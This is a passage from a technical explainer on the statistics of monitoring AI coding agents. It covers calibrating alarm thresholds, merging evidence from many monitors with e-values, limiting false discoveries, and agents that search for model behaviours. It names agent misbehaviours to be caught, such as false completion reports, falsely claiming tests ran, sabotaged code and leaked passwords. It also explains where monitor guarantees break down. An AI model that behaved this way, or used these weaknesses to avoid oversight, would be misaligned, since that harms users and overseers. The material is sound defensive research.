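where U is an upper confidence bound on the real false alarm rate. The real rate then stays within ε for all but a share δ of possible calibration sets. The operator pays for this assurance with a higher threshold and usually needs more data.

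Schirmer and colleagues compared both methods with both versions of E-valuator, giving all four the same scores and calibration data. In one experiment, the monitors looked for wrong solutions to mathematics problems by Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90% correctly, and by Mistral-7B, which solved 26%. Target false alarm rates ranged from 5% to 50%. Only E-valuator with the 1/α threshold exceeded its target, on Mistral's solutions at targets of 5% and 10%. It had the highest power at low targets, but only because it raised more false alarms than permitted. Conformal risk control had somewhat more power than the stricter single threshold, which had about the same power as E-valuator with the quantile threshold.

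The single-threshold monitors raised their correct alarms about halfway through the solutions, and E-valuator raised them much later. This comparison slightly favours the single-threshold monitors, because each monitor's average includes only the wrong solutions it caught. A monitor that also catches difficult cases near the end will have a later average, even if it catches the easy ones just as early.

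In two further experiments, on harmful text and on conversations in which people tried to provoke a model into misbehaving, all four monitors stayed within their limits. The single thresholds had the highest power on the harmful text, at close to 100%. E-valuator with the quantile threshold had the highest power on the conversations, though every monitor was below 80%. The single thresholds were again faster in both experiments.

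Given these results, much of E-valuator's advantage in its original comparison may have come from calibrating on whole runs, which works for raw scores too. Sadhuka and colleagues compared their method with verifier scores that had no calibrated limit on false alarms over a whole run. Accumulating evidence probably added little because the verifier reads everything up to the current step, so its latest score already reflects the earlier steps. Accumulation should help more when each score covers only one step, as in the flag example.

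Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge that a single threshold can make the monitor insensitive at the start of a session. This happens if scores on good sessions tend to rise as the conversation gets longer, because the last steps then determine the threshold. As future work, they suggest a separate threshold for each step.

### Which method to use

For the invented deployment, the best starting point is one threshold per monitor, calibrated on the highest score in each session. The deployment has nearly 10,000 good sessions a day, and one dangerous command can trigger the alarm immediately. The operator should recalibrate if sessions get longer. If a 0.05% limit has to hold with 95% confidence for one monitor's particular threshold, the stricter method with at least 5,990 sessions is the right choice.

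E-valuator with the quantile threshold is worth trying when bad behaviour leaves weak traces over many steps and the operator has realistic examples of it. It keeps the same kind of guarantee, so the operator can compare its power with the raw score's on held-out bad sessions and use the more powerful method. None of these experiments tested a target below 5%. One monitor's share here is 0.05%, which is 100 times stricter, and the methods could rank differently at that level.

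The 1/α threshold is the better choice when sessions have no maximum length or will run far beyond anything in the calibration set. It needs a reliable upper limit on how often good behaviour sets off a flag, given what came before. An operator might get this limit by design, for example by sending randomly chosen steps to a separate test with a known false alarm rate. Estimated ratios alone are not enough, as the chess games and Mistral's solutions show. E-processes are also useful for monitoring with no end date and for combining evidence across monitors.

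A schedule of planned looks suits periodic reviews of an average, such as a weekly estimate, during a 12-week trial, of the share of sessions with a false completion report. The number of looks is known, the average behaves predictably, and the schedule will usually detect a given change more often than a betting test with the same error limit.

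## Merging evidence from several monitors with e-values

Suppose each of the 20 monitors starts with $1 and bets against the session as it runs. Each monitor's running balance is an e-process. With Bonferroni shares of 0.05%, an alarm goes off when any balance reaches $2,000. The operator can instead average the 20 balances, which catches everything Bonferroni catches here and sometimes more.

### Why an average is always valid

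Let e₁, …, e₂₀ be the monitors' e-values for a session, and let w₁, …, w₂₀ be non-negative weights that add up to 1 and that the operator fixes in advance. In a good session,

E[w₁e₁ + … + w₂₀e₂₀] = w₁E[e₁] + … + w₂₀E[e₂₀] ≤ w₁ + … + w₂₀ = 1

The first step holds however the monitors' errors depend on each other, so the weighted average is itself an e-value. In betting terms, the operator splits one dollar equally among the 20 monitors.

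If the e-processes all use the same information, their average is also an e-process. By Ville's inequality, an alarm that goes off when the average reaches 100 will then do so in at most 1% of good sessions. If 19 of 20 monitors are near zero, the other has to reach about 2,000 to raise the alarm, as under Bonferroni. But if five monitors are at 500 and the rest are near zero, the average is 125, which raises the alarm even though none of the five would alone.

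A single e-value of 2,000 always puts the average at 100 or more, so averaging raises an alarm whenever Bonferroni would on the same e-values. *Testing with p\*-values* notes that averaging improves on Bonferroni everywhere for merging e-values, while no rule does so for merging p-values of unknown dependence.

The gain from averaging depends on how much the monitors duplicate each other. Averaging gains nothing on a password leak that only one monitor can detect. If all 20 monitors were copies, the average would equal the e-value of any one copy, so each copy would in effect have the whole 1%, with no joint calibration. In the flag example from the last section, the e-value in a bad session takes about 25 steps to reach 2,000. With five copies of that monitor, each needs to reach only 400, which takes about 20 steps.

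The amounts have to be high at the same step, because the operator can't simply average each monitor's highest value so far. That running maximum is not an e-value, since its expected value in a good session can exceed 1. *Family-wise Error Rate Control with E-values* (Hartog and Lei, 2026) shows that if the monitors are independent, averaging the maxima raises the bound on false alarms only slightly, to about 1.1% for 20 monitors and a 1% budget. Without independence, averaging the maxima amounts to using the harmonic mean p-value, which can flag up to 5.5% of good sessions.

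If one monitor's odds are wrong, the average is wrong too, but by less. For example, if one monitor's money averages $21 in good sessions instead of $1, and the other 19 still average $1, the mean of all 20 is $2, and the limit on false alarms doubles from 1% to 2%.

### No better rule without assumptions

Vovk and Wang (2019), in *E-values*, prove that no formula can give five monitors at 500 more than 125 if it treats all monitors alike and has to work under any dependence between them.

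A valid symmetric formula for merging e-values can exceed their average only where its own result is 1 or less, which is no evidence that a session is bad. For example, suppose a formula gives 150 whenever five of 20 monitors show 500 and the rest show zero, although the average is 125. Now imagine good sessions in which, with probability 1/125, five monitors picked at random show 500 and the rest show zero, and otherwise all 20 show zero. Each monitor shows 500 with probability 1/125 × 5/20, or 0.2%, so its expected value is 1 and it is a valid e-value. The formula's result has an expected value of at least 150/125 = 1.2, above the maximum of 1 for an e-value, so the formula is not valid.

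Wang (2024), in *The only admissible way of merging arbitrary e-values*, extends the result to formulas that favour some monitors. For every valid formula F there are non-negative weights, adding up to at most 1, such that

F(e₁, …, e_m) ≤ 1 + w₁(e₁ − 1) + … + w_m(e_m − 1)

The right-hand side is a weighted average of the e-values and the constant 1, where the weight on 1 is the part of the dollar that is not bet. Wang's proof uses advanced results from optimal transport theory. *A simple geometric proof for the characterisation of e-merging functions* (Clerico, 2025) replaces it with a short argument about planes and drops the requirement that the formula never fall when an e-value rises.

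The only remaining choice is the weights. If the deletion monitor gets half the weight, it can raise the alarm alone with an e-value of 200, while each of the others needs 3,800. Weighted Bonferroni likewise makes it easier for one monitor to raise the alarm and harder for the others.

### When multiplying is allowed

Multiplying e-values can give far larger numbers than averaging them. If two e-values are independent, the expected value of their product is the product of their expected values, which is at most 1. Independence is more than the proof needs, though. It is enough that the second e-value is valid given the first, meaning E[e₂ | e₁] ≤ 1, because then

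E[e₁e₂] = E[e₁ × E[e₂ | e₁]] ≤ E[e₁] ≤ 1

A single monitor relies on this when it multiplies its bets from step to step. Vovk and Wang imagine laboratories that report in turn, each making sure its result is valid given the earlier ones.

Two identical monitors badly violate the condition. Suppose each outputs an e-value of 10 in 10% of good sessions and zero in the rest, so its expected value is 1. The product of the two is then 100 in 10% of good sessions. An alarm threshold of 100 should produce false alarms in at most 1% of good sessions, so the actual rate is ten times the limit. The average of the two equals the e-value of one monitor alone, so it never exceeds 10 and raises no alarm.

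Vovk and Wang also describe a compromise for independent e-values, which multiplies the two e-values from each pair of monitors and averages the 190 products. The table shows the results of applying all three rules to three sessions.

| Rule | Dependence it allows | One monitor at 2,000, the rest at 0.5 | Five at 500, the rest at 0.01 | All 20 at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Any | 100 | 125 | 2 |
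| Average over pairs | Independent, or each valid given the earlier ones | 100 | 13,160 | 4 |
| Product | Independent, or each valid given the earlier ones | 0.004 | Practically zero | About 1 million |

The product works well when every monitor provides a little evidence. If all the e-values are at least 1, no valid rule for independent e-values gives a larger combined e-value. But 20 different monitors rarely all give e-values of at least 1, and 19 mildly reassuring results are enough to cancel a strong signal from the last monitor. So even with independent monitors, the operator would want the average or the pairs.

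Products of e-values work better for long runs of weak, independent observations. Vovk and Wang simulated 10,000 such observations, each shifted by a tenth of a standard deviation. The product was smaller than the reciprocal of Fisher's p-value for about the first 2,000 observations and then caught up.

Monitors that read the same session are not independent. An operator could make the product of their e-values valid by calibrating the second monitor separately for each possible output of the first, but that requires a calibration set for each output. *Merging sequential e-values via martingales* (2020) notes that p-values are easy to merge when they are independent and hard to merge otherwise, while the reverse is true of e-values.

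### Which monitor was right

An average of 125 is evidence against the hypothesis that everything in the session is acceptable. It doesn't show which kind of bad behaviour occurred, which matters when each monitor triggers its own action.

Bonferroni solves this by naming every monitor whose e-value is at least m/α, or 2,000 here. Closed testing is a more powerful way to keep the chance of naming any monitor wrongly at 1%:

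1. For every possible group of monitors, compute the average of their e-values.
2. Name a monitor only if every group that contains it has an average of at least 1/α, or 100.

The procedure can wrongly name a monitor only if the average e-value across all monitors whose null hypothesis is true in the session is 100 or more. That average is itself an e-value, so the chance of this is at most 1%.

Each monitor belongs to 524,288 groups, but nobody has to check them all. The hardest group for a monitor to pass is the one that contains it and every other monitor below 100. Hartog and Lei use this to reduce the procedure, called e-Holm when all monitors have equal weight, to a single threshold. It names monitor *i* if

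eᵢ ≥ 1/α + the sum of (1/α − eⱼ) over all monitors *j* with eⱼ < 1/α

If five monitors have e-values of 500 and the other 15 have e-values of zero, the threshold is 100 + 15 × 100 = 1,600, so e-Holm names none of them. If the deletion monitor's e-value were 1,700 and the other four were still at 500, e-Holm would name it. Holm's method, applied to the p-values 1/e, would still require an e-value of at least 2,000.

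The saving is largest when many monitors have strong evidence. In a simulation with ten tests, Hartog and Lei found that e-Holm clearly beat Holm's method on ordinary p-values when a large share of the effects were real. In a session with one leaked password, few monitors would have strong evidence, so the saving would be smaller.

Even when closed testing can't identify any individual true alarm, it can show that a group of monitors contains at least one. It supports this claim if the group, and every larger group containing it, has an average e-value of 100 or more. For any four of the five monitors at 500, the larger group with the lowest average adds the 15 monitors at zero and leaves out the fifth. Its average is 2,000 / 19, or about 105. Every set of four therefore contains at least one true alarm, so at least two of the five alarms are true. The 1% limit covers all these claims together,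 but the reviewer still has to find out which ones are true alarms.

Naming a monitor requires a stronger condition on the e-values than flagging a session does. The deletion monitor's e-value must have an expected value of at most 1 in every session without a destructive deletion, including sessions where the agent leaks a password. An operator who calibrated only on good sessions has not checked this. If leaks also raise the deletion monitor's e-values, the 1% limit on flagging good sessions still holds, but the limit on naming the wrong monitor may not. Holm's method on p-values has the same weakness.

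Hartog and Lei also prove that the error level can wait until after the results are in. Pick any level α̂ in light of the data, and count 1/α̂ if the procedure names any monitor wrongly at that level and zero otherwise. The expected count is at most 1. For Holm's method on p-values it can be infinite. This would help an operator who, after seeing the evidence, has to decide between masking a password and suspending an account, since the second action deserves a much stricter level. (For limiting the share of false alarms instead, the e-Benjamini–Hochberg procedure takes the same e-values as input.)

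### Starting from p-values

Conformal calibration produces p-values, so an operator who wants to average them has to convert them first. The standard conversion is

e = k × p^(k − 1)

for a number *k* between 0 and 1, fixed in advance. The result is an e-value because the area under the curve from p = 0 to p = 1 is exactly 1. Any other decreasing function with an area of at most 1 also works. One option averages the formula over all values of *k*, which gives (1 − p + p ln p) / (p (ln p)²).

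Converting a p-value to an e-value loses much of the evidence. With 20 monitors, a p-value of 0.05% is just small enough for a Bonferroni alarm, and the corresponding threshold for an e-value is 2,000. The table shows what this p-value converts to, and how small a p-value would have to be to reach 2,000.

| Conversion | e-value when p = 0.05% | p-value needed for 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| k = 0.5 | 22 | 1 in 16 million |
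| Averaged over all k | 34 | 1 in 320,000 |
| k = 0.13, the best choice for p = 0.05% | 97 | 1 in 65,000 |
| 2,000 if p is at most 0.05%, otherwise zero | 2,000 | 1 in 2,000 |

With conformal p-values, the last column is also roughly the number of calibration sessions the monitor needs. Vovk and Wang show that no conversion can give more than 1/p. An all-or-nothing bet like the one in the last row is the only kind that reaches 1/p, and it does so at a single p-value chosen beforehand. The average of 20 such bets reaches 100 exactly when at least one p-value is 0.05% or less, which is the Bonferroni rule, so Bonferroni is already an average of e-values.

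For this deployment, converting with any *k* and then averaging can never raise an alarm unless Bonferroni does too. The average can reach 100 only if at least one e-value does. At a p-value of 0.05% even the best *k* gives only 97, so that monitor's p-value must be below 0.05%, which is enough for Bonferroni to raise the alarm. *Admissible ways of merging p-values under arbitrary dependence* (2020) also calls merging p-values through one fixed conversion a poor procedure. It fixes this by choosing the conversion separately for each error level, as the all-or-nothing bet does.

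E-values built directly from the data are not always better than e-values converted from p-values. Rognon-Vael and Rossell (2026), in *e-values for multiplicity control in multiverse analysis*, compared three ways to get e-values for regression studies that test many treatments and outcomes at once. Converted p-values had much more power than the two general-purpose constructions. They also report that methods using p-values directly are usually even more powerful when their assumptions hold. Hartog and Lei likewise expect p-value methods to have more power whenever the sample size is fixed and good p-values exist.

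An operator who reads each session once, after it ends, should therefore stay with Bonferroni or the jointly calibrated minimum. Averaging e-values makes sense for monitors that already accumulate evidence by betting. If only a few monitors in the bank produce p-values, the operator can convert those to e-values and include them in the average.

### Monitors that see different things

Suppose one monitor reads only the agent's actions, and another also reads its private reasoning. The action monitor places the bet from the last section. Given the past actions in a good session, the bet is fair and has a 2% chance of a flag, which multiplies the money by 10.

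The action monitor's bets are not fair to anyone who can read the reasoning and see what the agent will do next. Suppose this person lets the session run for one more step if the next action will draw a flag, and otherwise stops it at once. When the session stops, the action monitor has $10 with probability 2% and $1 with probability 98%, an average of $1.18. That is above the $1 limit for an e-process, so the guarantee no longer holds, even though every bet was fair given the actions.

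If an alarm goes off when the average of the two monitors' e-values crosses 100, the stopping time depends on both monitors, even if nobody intended it to.

Choe and Ramdas (2026) study this problem in *Combining Evidence Across Filtrations*, where a filtration is the information available at each step. In their counterexample, each entry in a stream of zeros and ones is independently 1 with probability 30%, so the null hypothesis that the stream is random in this sense is true. One e-process bets on conformal p-values, which compare each new entry with the earlier ones, and its guarantee covers only stopping rules that use those p-values. Choe and Ramdas instead stopped at the first run of five zeros in the raw data. Over 10,000 repetitions, the e-process averaged 1.39 at the stop.

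A second e-process, valid for the raw data, averaged 0.25 at the same stop. The plain average of the two would have been 0.82, so the first process's fault would not have shown, but only because the second was far enough below 1 to offset it. With a second process that stood at 1, the average would have been about 1.2.

Their repair is a function called an adjuster, which the operator applies to the highest value the e-process has reached so far. The adjuster they recommend by default is

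A(e) = (e − 1 − ln e) / (ln e)²

The average uses the action monitor's highest value, adjusted by the function A. The monitor that reads both reasoning and actions needs no adjustment, because it has all the information the action monitor has. If one monitor read only reasoning and the other only actions, both would need adjustment.

The proof uses p-values. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the action monitor's money *ever* reaches 1/*a* in a good session is at most *a*. This bound holds regardless of who decides to stop or what they know, so it holds even for someone who reads the reasoning. One divided by the highest value so far is therefore a valid p-value at any stopping time, and the adjuster converts it back into an e-value. In the counterexample, the adjusted process averaged 0.60.

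The adjuster loses as much evidence as the conversion table shows, because it is the conversion averaged over all *k*. A highest value of 2,000 shrinks to 34, and a lone action monitor would need to reach about 320,000 to raise the alarm. In one of Choe and Ramdas's simulations, an e-process that had reached about 10,000 gave a combined value of only about 100. The adjusted value partly makes up for this loss by never falling when later steps look harmless. Choe and Ramdas also prove that any increasing function of the highest value that works for every e-process must be an adjuster. A method that loses less evidence would have to use something other than the highest value, or exploit the details of a particular problem.

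Separate alarms avoid this penalty. If each monitor raises its own alarm when its e-process reaches 2,000, Ville's inequality limits its false-alarm probability to 0.05%, regardless of what information the other monitors use. By the union bound, the probability of any false alarm is at most the sum of these limits.

The operator can keep part of the benefit of averaging by grouping the monitors by what they read. Suppose 12 monitors read reasoning and actions, and eight read only actions. The operator adds up the money within each group and raises an alarm when either total reaches 2,000. In the first group, that total is an average of 2,000 / 12, which a good session reaches with probability at most 0.6%. The limit for the second group is 0.4%, so the probability of a false alarm is at most 1%. A single monitor can still raise the alarm by reaching 2,000, and so can five monitors at 500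 each if they are in the same group. If three are in one group and two in the other, the totals are 1,500 and 1,000, and there is no alarm.

Monitors can share a group only if the odds of each bet are fair given all the data available to the group so far, including the other monitors' scores. Reading the same text does not guarantee this. A monitor whose odds are fair only given its own past scores belongs in its own group.

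## Limiting the share of alerts that are false in a batch

Suppose the operator audits the coding agent for 20 suspected bad habits, such as falsely claiming to have run tests when the user mentions a deadline. For each habit, the operator runs the agent on fresh tasks and computes a p-value for the null hypothesis that the agent doesn't have it. Engineers will investigate every reported habit and can tolerate one wasted investigation in ten, so the operator limits the false discovery rate to 10%. Because all 20 results arrive before anyone acts, the operator can use the whole batch to choose the p-value threshold for reporting a habit.

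### The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure

Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published the standard method in 1995. For *m* tests and a target α, it works like this:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the *k*-th smallest with kα/m.
3. Find the largest *k* for which the p-value is at or below that level.
4. Report the *k* tests with the smallest p-values.

With 20 tests and a 10% target, the levels are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015 and so on. If the three smallest p-values are 0.004, 0.009 and 0.014 and the rest are large, the operator reports three habits. Under a Bonferroni correction with the same 10%, every test would have to meet the 0.005 level, and the operator would report only the first.

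Holm's method stops at the first p-value that misses its level, whereas Benjamini–Hochberg uses the last one that meets its level. If the second p-value were 0.012, it would miss its level of 0.010, but the third would still meet its level of 0.015, so all three would go into the report.

The levels come from estimating the share of reports that are false. At a threshold of 0.015, 20 tests produce at most 20 × 0.015 = 0.3 false reports on average. If there are three reports, the estimated false share is about 0.3 / 3 = 10%.

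The proof for independent p-values makes this exact. Take a test *i* whose null hypothesis is true, and let Rᵢ be the number of reports there would be if its p-value were zero. The operator reports test *i* exactly when its p-value is at most αRᵢ/m, and the total number of reports is then Rᵢ. Since Rᵢ depends only on the other p-values, the expected contribution of test *i* to the false share is at most

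(αRᵢ/m) × (1/Rᵢ) = α/m

Adding this up over the m₀ tests with true null hypotheses gives a false discovery rate of at most αm₀/m. If the agent has three of the 20 habits, the limit is 8.5% rather than 10%.

### When the tests depend on each other

The proof fails if Rᵢ and the p-value of test *i* are dependent. Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli showed in 2001 that the same limit still holds under a form of positive dependence. Roughly, when a test with a true null hypothesis has a lower p-value, the other p-values must not tend to be higher. Bates and colleagues proved that conformal p-values from one shared calibration set meet this condition when the sessions are independent. Goeman (2026), in *A Uniform Improvement of the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure via e-Closure*, points out that the condition is not necessary and that the procedure appears to work for many distributions that violate it.

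With no assumption about dependence, the limit grows by the same factor as for Simes's method, 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m. Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, note that no smaller factor works in general. With 20 tests, a 10% target guarantees only a 36% limit. With 10,000 tests, the factor is about 9.8 and the limit is 98%, which is too high to be useful.

The Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure restores the 10% guarantee by dividing every level by the same factor. In the audit, the first three levels fall to 0.0014, 0.0028 and 0.0042, and the operator reports nothing.

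### A day's sessions as one batch

The operator might also treat a day's 10,000 sessions as a batch, with one p-value for each. If only one session stands out, it needs a p-value of 0.001% or lower to be flagged, the same threshold as under a Bonferroni correction for the whole day. With about one bad session a day, the method therefore gains almost nothing over Bonferroni. At that threshold, the monitor from the earlier power table, whose scores rise by three standard deviations on bad behaviour, catches 10% of bad sessions.

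Limiting the share of false alerts helps much more when bad sessions are more common. If 100 of the 10,000 sessions were bad, perhaps because attackers had found a new trick, the same monitor would catch about 36 of them and raise about four false alerts. With the Bonferroni correction, it would still catch only about ten.

The procedure can miss its target badly if it is run only on sessions that the monitors have already flagged. Suppose the operator takes the 100 sessions with a p-value of 1% or less and applies a 10% target with m = 100. The level for the hundredth session is then 10%, so all 100 pass, although about 99 of them are false. These sessions were selected for having p-values of 1% or less, so passing a 10% level adds no evidence that an alert is real.

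Wang and Ramdas give a correction for e-values that works after any kind of selection. The operator multiplies the target by the share of tests kept, which here lowers it from 10% to 0.1%. A session that stands out alone must then meet the same threshold as in the full batch, so filtering doesn't make it easier to flag.

Fresh evidence does justify one. A second monitor could examine the 100 flagged sessions, with m = 100 and a level of 0.1% for a lone report. The operator would have to calibrate it on sessions that the first monitors flagged and reviewers then cleared, because the acceptable sessions it examines will also have been flagged. Calibration would require 999 such sessions, or about ten days of reviews.

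### The version for e-values

Wang and Ramdas adapted the procedure to e-values and called the result e-BH. The operator sorts the e-values from largest to smallest, finds the largest *k* for which the *k*-th e-value is at least m/(αk), and reports the top *k*.

For 20 tests and a 10% target, m/α is 200. The largest e-value has to reach 200, or the second largest 100, or the third largest 66.7. If the three largest are 150, 110 and 70, the third passes and the operator reports all three. Bonferroni for e-values reports none, because it requires 200 from each. If the other 17 e-values are zero, e-Holm requires 180 and also reports none.

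The guarantee holds under any dependence, and the proof takes three lines. Let R be the number of reports. Every reported e-value satisfies eᵢ ≥ m/(αR), which rearranges to 1/R ≤ αeᵢ/m. Each false report adds 1/R to the false share, so

false share ≤ sum of αeᵢ/m over all tests with true null hypotheses

Each e-value in that sum has an expected value of at most 1, so the false discovery rate is at most αm₀/m. The proof only adds expected values, so it holds however the e-values depend on each other. The proof doesn't carry over to p-values, because 1/p has an infinite expected value when p is uniformly distributed and so is not an e-value.

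If the e-values are slightly wrong, so that their expected value under the null hypothesis is 1.2 instead of 1, the same argument shows that the limit rises from 10% to 12%. Wang and Ramdas know of no comparably simple result for p-values.

As with merging, operators who start with p-values should usually stay with them. The formula e = 0.5/√p converts the audit's p-values of 0.004, 0.009 and 0.014 to e-values of 7.9, 5.3 and 4.2, which are far too small to report. Rognon-Vael and Rossell recommend e-values mainly for studies with relatively large samples, because smaller studies may yield few findings. If the operator knows an e-value's distribution under the null hypothesis, boosting can recover some of the loss by multiplying the e-value by a factor small enough that the proof still holds. This factor is typically between 1.3 and 10 in Wang and Ramdas's stylised examples.

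### Getting more reports from the same evidence

Both procedures guarantee αm₀/m when the operator asked only for α. Xu, Solari and colleagues (2025), in *Bringing Closure to False Discovery Rate Control*, use that slack by extending closed testing, which the previous section used to decide which monitors to name. Their closed version of e-BH allows the operator to report a set R if every possible group S of tests satisfies

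average e-value in S ≥ (number of tests in both R and S) / (α × number of tests in R)

One of these groups consists of exactly the tests whose null hypotheses are true, though nobody knows which group it is. For that group, the right-hand side is the false share divided by α, so the false share is at most α times an average of valid e-values. The expected false share is therefore at most α.

Suppose the three largest e-values in the audit are 80, 65 and 62, and the other 17 are zero. Under e-BH the operator reports none, since the third would need to be at least 66.7. The closed version lets the operator report all three. Its requirement is hardest to meet for groups that contain all 17 zeros. Adding only the 62 to the zeros gives an average of 3.44, above the required 3.33. Adding the 65 and the 62 gives 6.68, above the required 6.67, and adding all three gives 10.35, above the required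 10.

Xu and colleagues compared e-BH with its closed version by using e-values to test which of 426 cryptocurrencies had positive average returns. Under a buy-and-hold strategy and a 20% target, e-BH reported 18 coins and the closed version reported 68. The closed version involves too many groups to check one by one, but a shortcut avoids this, and free software in R and Python implements it.

Closure also improves the methods for p-values. Xu and colleagues constructed a closed Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, and Goeman later constructed a closed Benjamini–Hochberg procedure that requires the same positive-dependence condition as the original. Neither closed method ever reports fewer tests than the method it replaces. The table gives the number of reports at a 10% target on two well-known data sets.

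| Method | Dependence it allows | US school test data, 34 tests | Leukaemia gene data, 7,128 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benjamini–Yekutieli | Any | 8 | 743 |
| Closed Benjamini–Yekutieli | Any | 11 | 799 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | Positive | 12 | 1,605 |
| Closed Benjamini–Hochberg | Positive | 15 | 1,688 |

On the gene data, the dependence assumption matters far more than closure. Goeman also finds that closed Benjamini–Hochberg gains most when many null hypotheses are false. In a batch of mostly acceptable sessions, m₀/m is close to 1, so closure can add few rejections. In the audit with p-values of 0.004, 0.009 and 0.014, even closed Benjamini–Yekutieli rejects no hypotheses.

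### Agents that search for bad behaviour

The audit assumed that someone had already listed 20 suspected habits. Language models can now draw up such lists themselves, test a model and report what they find. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026), Madras, Wang and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured how many of these reports are true. They looked for general patterns rather than single failures. For example, they confirmed that an image generator draws more orange cats when the prompt describes a gentle cat than when it describes an aggressive one.

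They ran five tasks. Two involved text, such as finding dishes for which a model writes longer recipes in French than in English, and three involved images, such as finding prompts that produce images with unusually many right-handed people. They first tried five methods that rely on a language model's judgement with no statistical test. In the simplest, they asked the target model to describe its own behaviour. In the most elaborate, they used an investigator agent that chose each query based on earlier answers and kept a research log.

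Each of the five methods had an average false discovery rate of roughly 40% or more across the tasks, with rates on individual tasks ranging from 8% to 100%. In one false report, an image model was asked about itself and predicted that it would often fail to mirror dense or fragmented patterns, with a success rate well below 90%. In testing, it succeeded 99 times out of 100.

No list of a model's true behaviours exists, so Madras and colleagues used replication to estimate the share of reported patterns that were false. They retested every reported pattern on 100 fresh queries and computed a new p-value for each. Their main estimate, due to the statistician John Storey, is twice the number of new p-values above 0.5, divided by the number of reports. A true pattern's p-value is rarely above 0.5 and a false pattern's is above it half the time, so doubling the count estimates the number of false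 patterns.

The estimate is too high if the model does the opposite of what a report claims, because nearly all p-values for such reports exceed 0.5 and the doubling counts them twice. As a check, the researchers counted a report as false whenever its new p-value was above 0.05. That count can include true reports, because 100 queries can miss a small but real effect. The two estimates mostly agreed on average. For the investigator agent on text, they were 27% and 38%.

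### Filtering the reports with e-BH

Madras and colleagues then split each method's query budget equally between searching and testing. They tested each report on new queries, converted the p-value to an e-value and applied boosted e-BH with a 10% target. On the text tasks, every method's average false discovery rate fell to 2% or less.

The filter worked less well on images. In the task about right-handed people, four of the five methods had estimated rates between 17% and 29%. The confidence interval for the method of asking the target model about itself was 19% to 42%, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The researchers suspect that some reports were too loosely worded to test properly. The p-value for such a report may belong to a different claim from the one in the report, and correcting for multiple tests can't fix that.

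Filtering also produced 36% fewer true discoveries on average with the same total number of queries. Some of that loss probably comes from using half the queries for tests, and some from the strict threshold.

### How DISCO recovers power

The threshold is strict partly because the operator has to fix *m* in advance. An agent that invents patterns as it goes doesn't know how many it will test, so the operator has to set *m* to the largest number it could test. If the budget allows 40 patterns and the agent tests only 10, every e-value has to be four times as large as it would if *m* were 10.

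Setting m to the final number of patterns tested instead is not safe. Suppose an agent has a 10% target for the false discovery rate and every pattern it tests is false. Its first e-value is 10 with probability 10% and zero otherwise. If the e-value is 10, the agent stops with m = 1 and reports a false pattern. If not, it tests nine more patterns, whose e-values are all 11.1 with probability 9% and all zero otherwise. Nine e-values of 11.1 are just enough for a report when m = 10. Every e-value is valid, but the false discovery rate is 10% + 90% × 9%, or about 18%.

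DISCO, the method that Madras and colleagues propose, uses the final count but restricts how the agent can react to the evidence. In each round, the agent picks an existing pattern or invents a new one, sends a batch of queries to the target model, computes a p-value, and multiplies the pattern's running evidence by the resulting e-value. When the budget runs out, the researchers apply e-BH with *m* set to the number of patterns tested. The guarantee rests on four assumptions:

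- The agent stops testing a pattern for good once its evidence reaches a fixed ceiling or it has had a fixed number of rounds. The experiments used a ceiling of 50 and three rounds.
- When choosing what to test next, the agent sees only a coarse label for each pattern's evidence, such as "moderate", and none of the target model's answers.
- The distribution of the p-values for false patterns is known.
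- The target model's answer depends only on the current query and not on earlier ones.

The coarse labels keep the final count from depending on the details of the evidence. What remains is the chance that a false pattern reaches the ceiling, and the bound includes it as a separate term:

false discovery rate ≤ α × E_A + K × P_H

E_A is the largest expected evidence for a false pattern that stays below the ceiling, P_H is the probability that a false pattern reaches the ceiling, and K is the largest number of patterns the budget allows. The researchers estimate E_A and P_H by simulation. For typical settings and α = 5%, the bound is between 4.6% and 11%, and the researchers can lower α to compensate.

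The main experiments used a second version of the guarantee, calculated after each run. It limits the rate to 10% as long as no false pattern has reached the ceiling. That condition could fail in about 3% of runs on average. If every alert in those runs is counted as false, the overall limit is about 13%.

The next table gives averages per run at a 10% target. In the third row, the agent could see all the evidence, but *m* was the largest possible number of patterns. In the last row, the agent reported any pattern whose evidence reached 10, without correcting for the number of patterns.

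| Method | True discoveries, text | False discovery rate, text | True discoveries, images | False discovery rate, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator agent, judgement only | 4.0 | 27% | 3.5 | 53% |
| Investigator agent with e-BH | 3.0 | 2% | 2.4 | 10% |
| Round-by-round testing, largest possible *m* | 4.4 | 1% | 4.1 | Below 1% |
| DISCO | 7.1 | Below 1% | 6.9 | 1% |
| Round-by-round testing, no correction | 7.9 | 1% | 5.9 | 1% |

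DISCO found about 60% to 70% more true patterns than the same kind of search with a fixed *m*. Hiding the evidence from the agent did no visible harm. On text, runs with coarse labels found 8.9 true patterns on average, compared with 5.3 for a DISCO variant that showed the agent exact values.

The comparison with the investigator agent is harder to interpret. On the text tasks, the methods that relied on judgement mostly averaged exactly 7.5 reports per run, probably because they hit a preset maximum, and DISCO had no such limit.

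The last row suggests that most of the error control in these tasks came from testing on fresh queries, and little from the correction for multiple tests. The correction matters more when true patterns are rare. In a simulation with a few patterns scattered through a large space, the uncorrected rule exceeded its target at every level from 1% to 20%, while DISCO stayed within it.

DISCO tests a model by sending it queries rather than by monitoring live traffic. It can collect 50 more answers whenever a pattern looks promising, but a monitor cannot make a user repeat a session. A deployed agent that remembers earlier sessions would also violate the fourth assumption. The operator could use DISCO before a release, or afterwards to check whether a few flagged sessions reflect how the model generally behaves.

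### What a 10% false discovery rate leaves open

The guarantee limits the average share of false reports over many batches, so an operator whose reports are all true in nine batches and all false in the tenth meets a 10% target. By Markov's inequality, the chance that at least half of a batch's reports are false is at most 10% / 50%, or one in five. This limit may be too weak for a customer who receives a single audit.

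The rate also counts every false report equally, even though a false claim that the agent sabotaged code does far more harm than a false claim that it writes untidy logs. Wang and Ramdas allow the operator to multiply the e-values by weights fixed in advance. Tests with larger weights become easier to report, but a false report from one of them still counts the same as any other.

The guarantee also doesn't cover a selection from the report. With e-values of 150, 110 and 70, the operator may report all three habits. Someone who passes on only the most alarming one, at 150, has no 10% guarantee for it, because e-BH requires an e-value of at least 200 to report a single habit. According to Xu and colleagues, a method can keep its limit for every possible selection only if it also limits the family-wise error rate.

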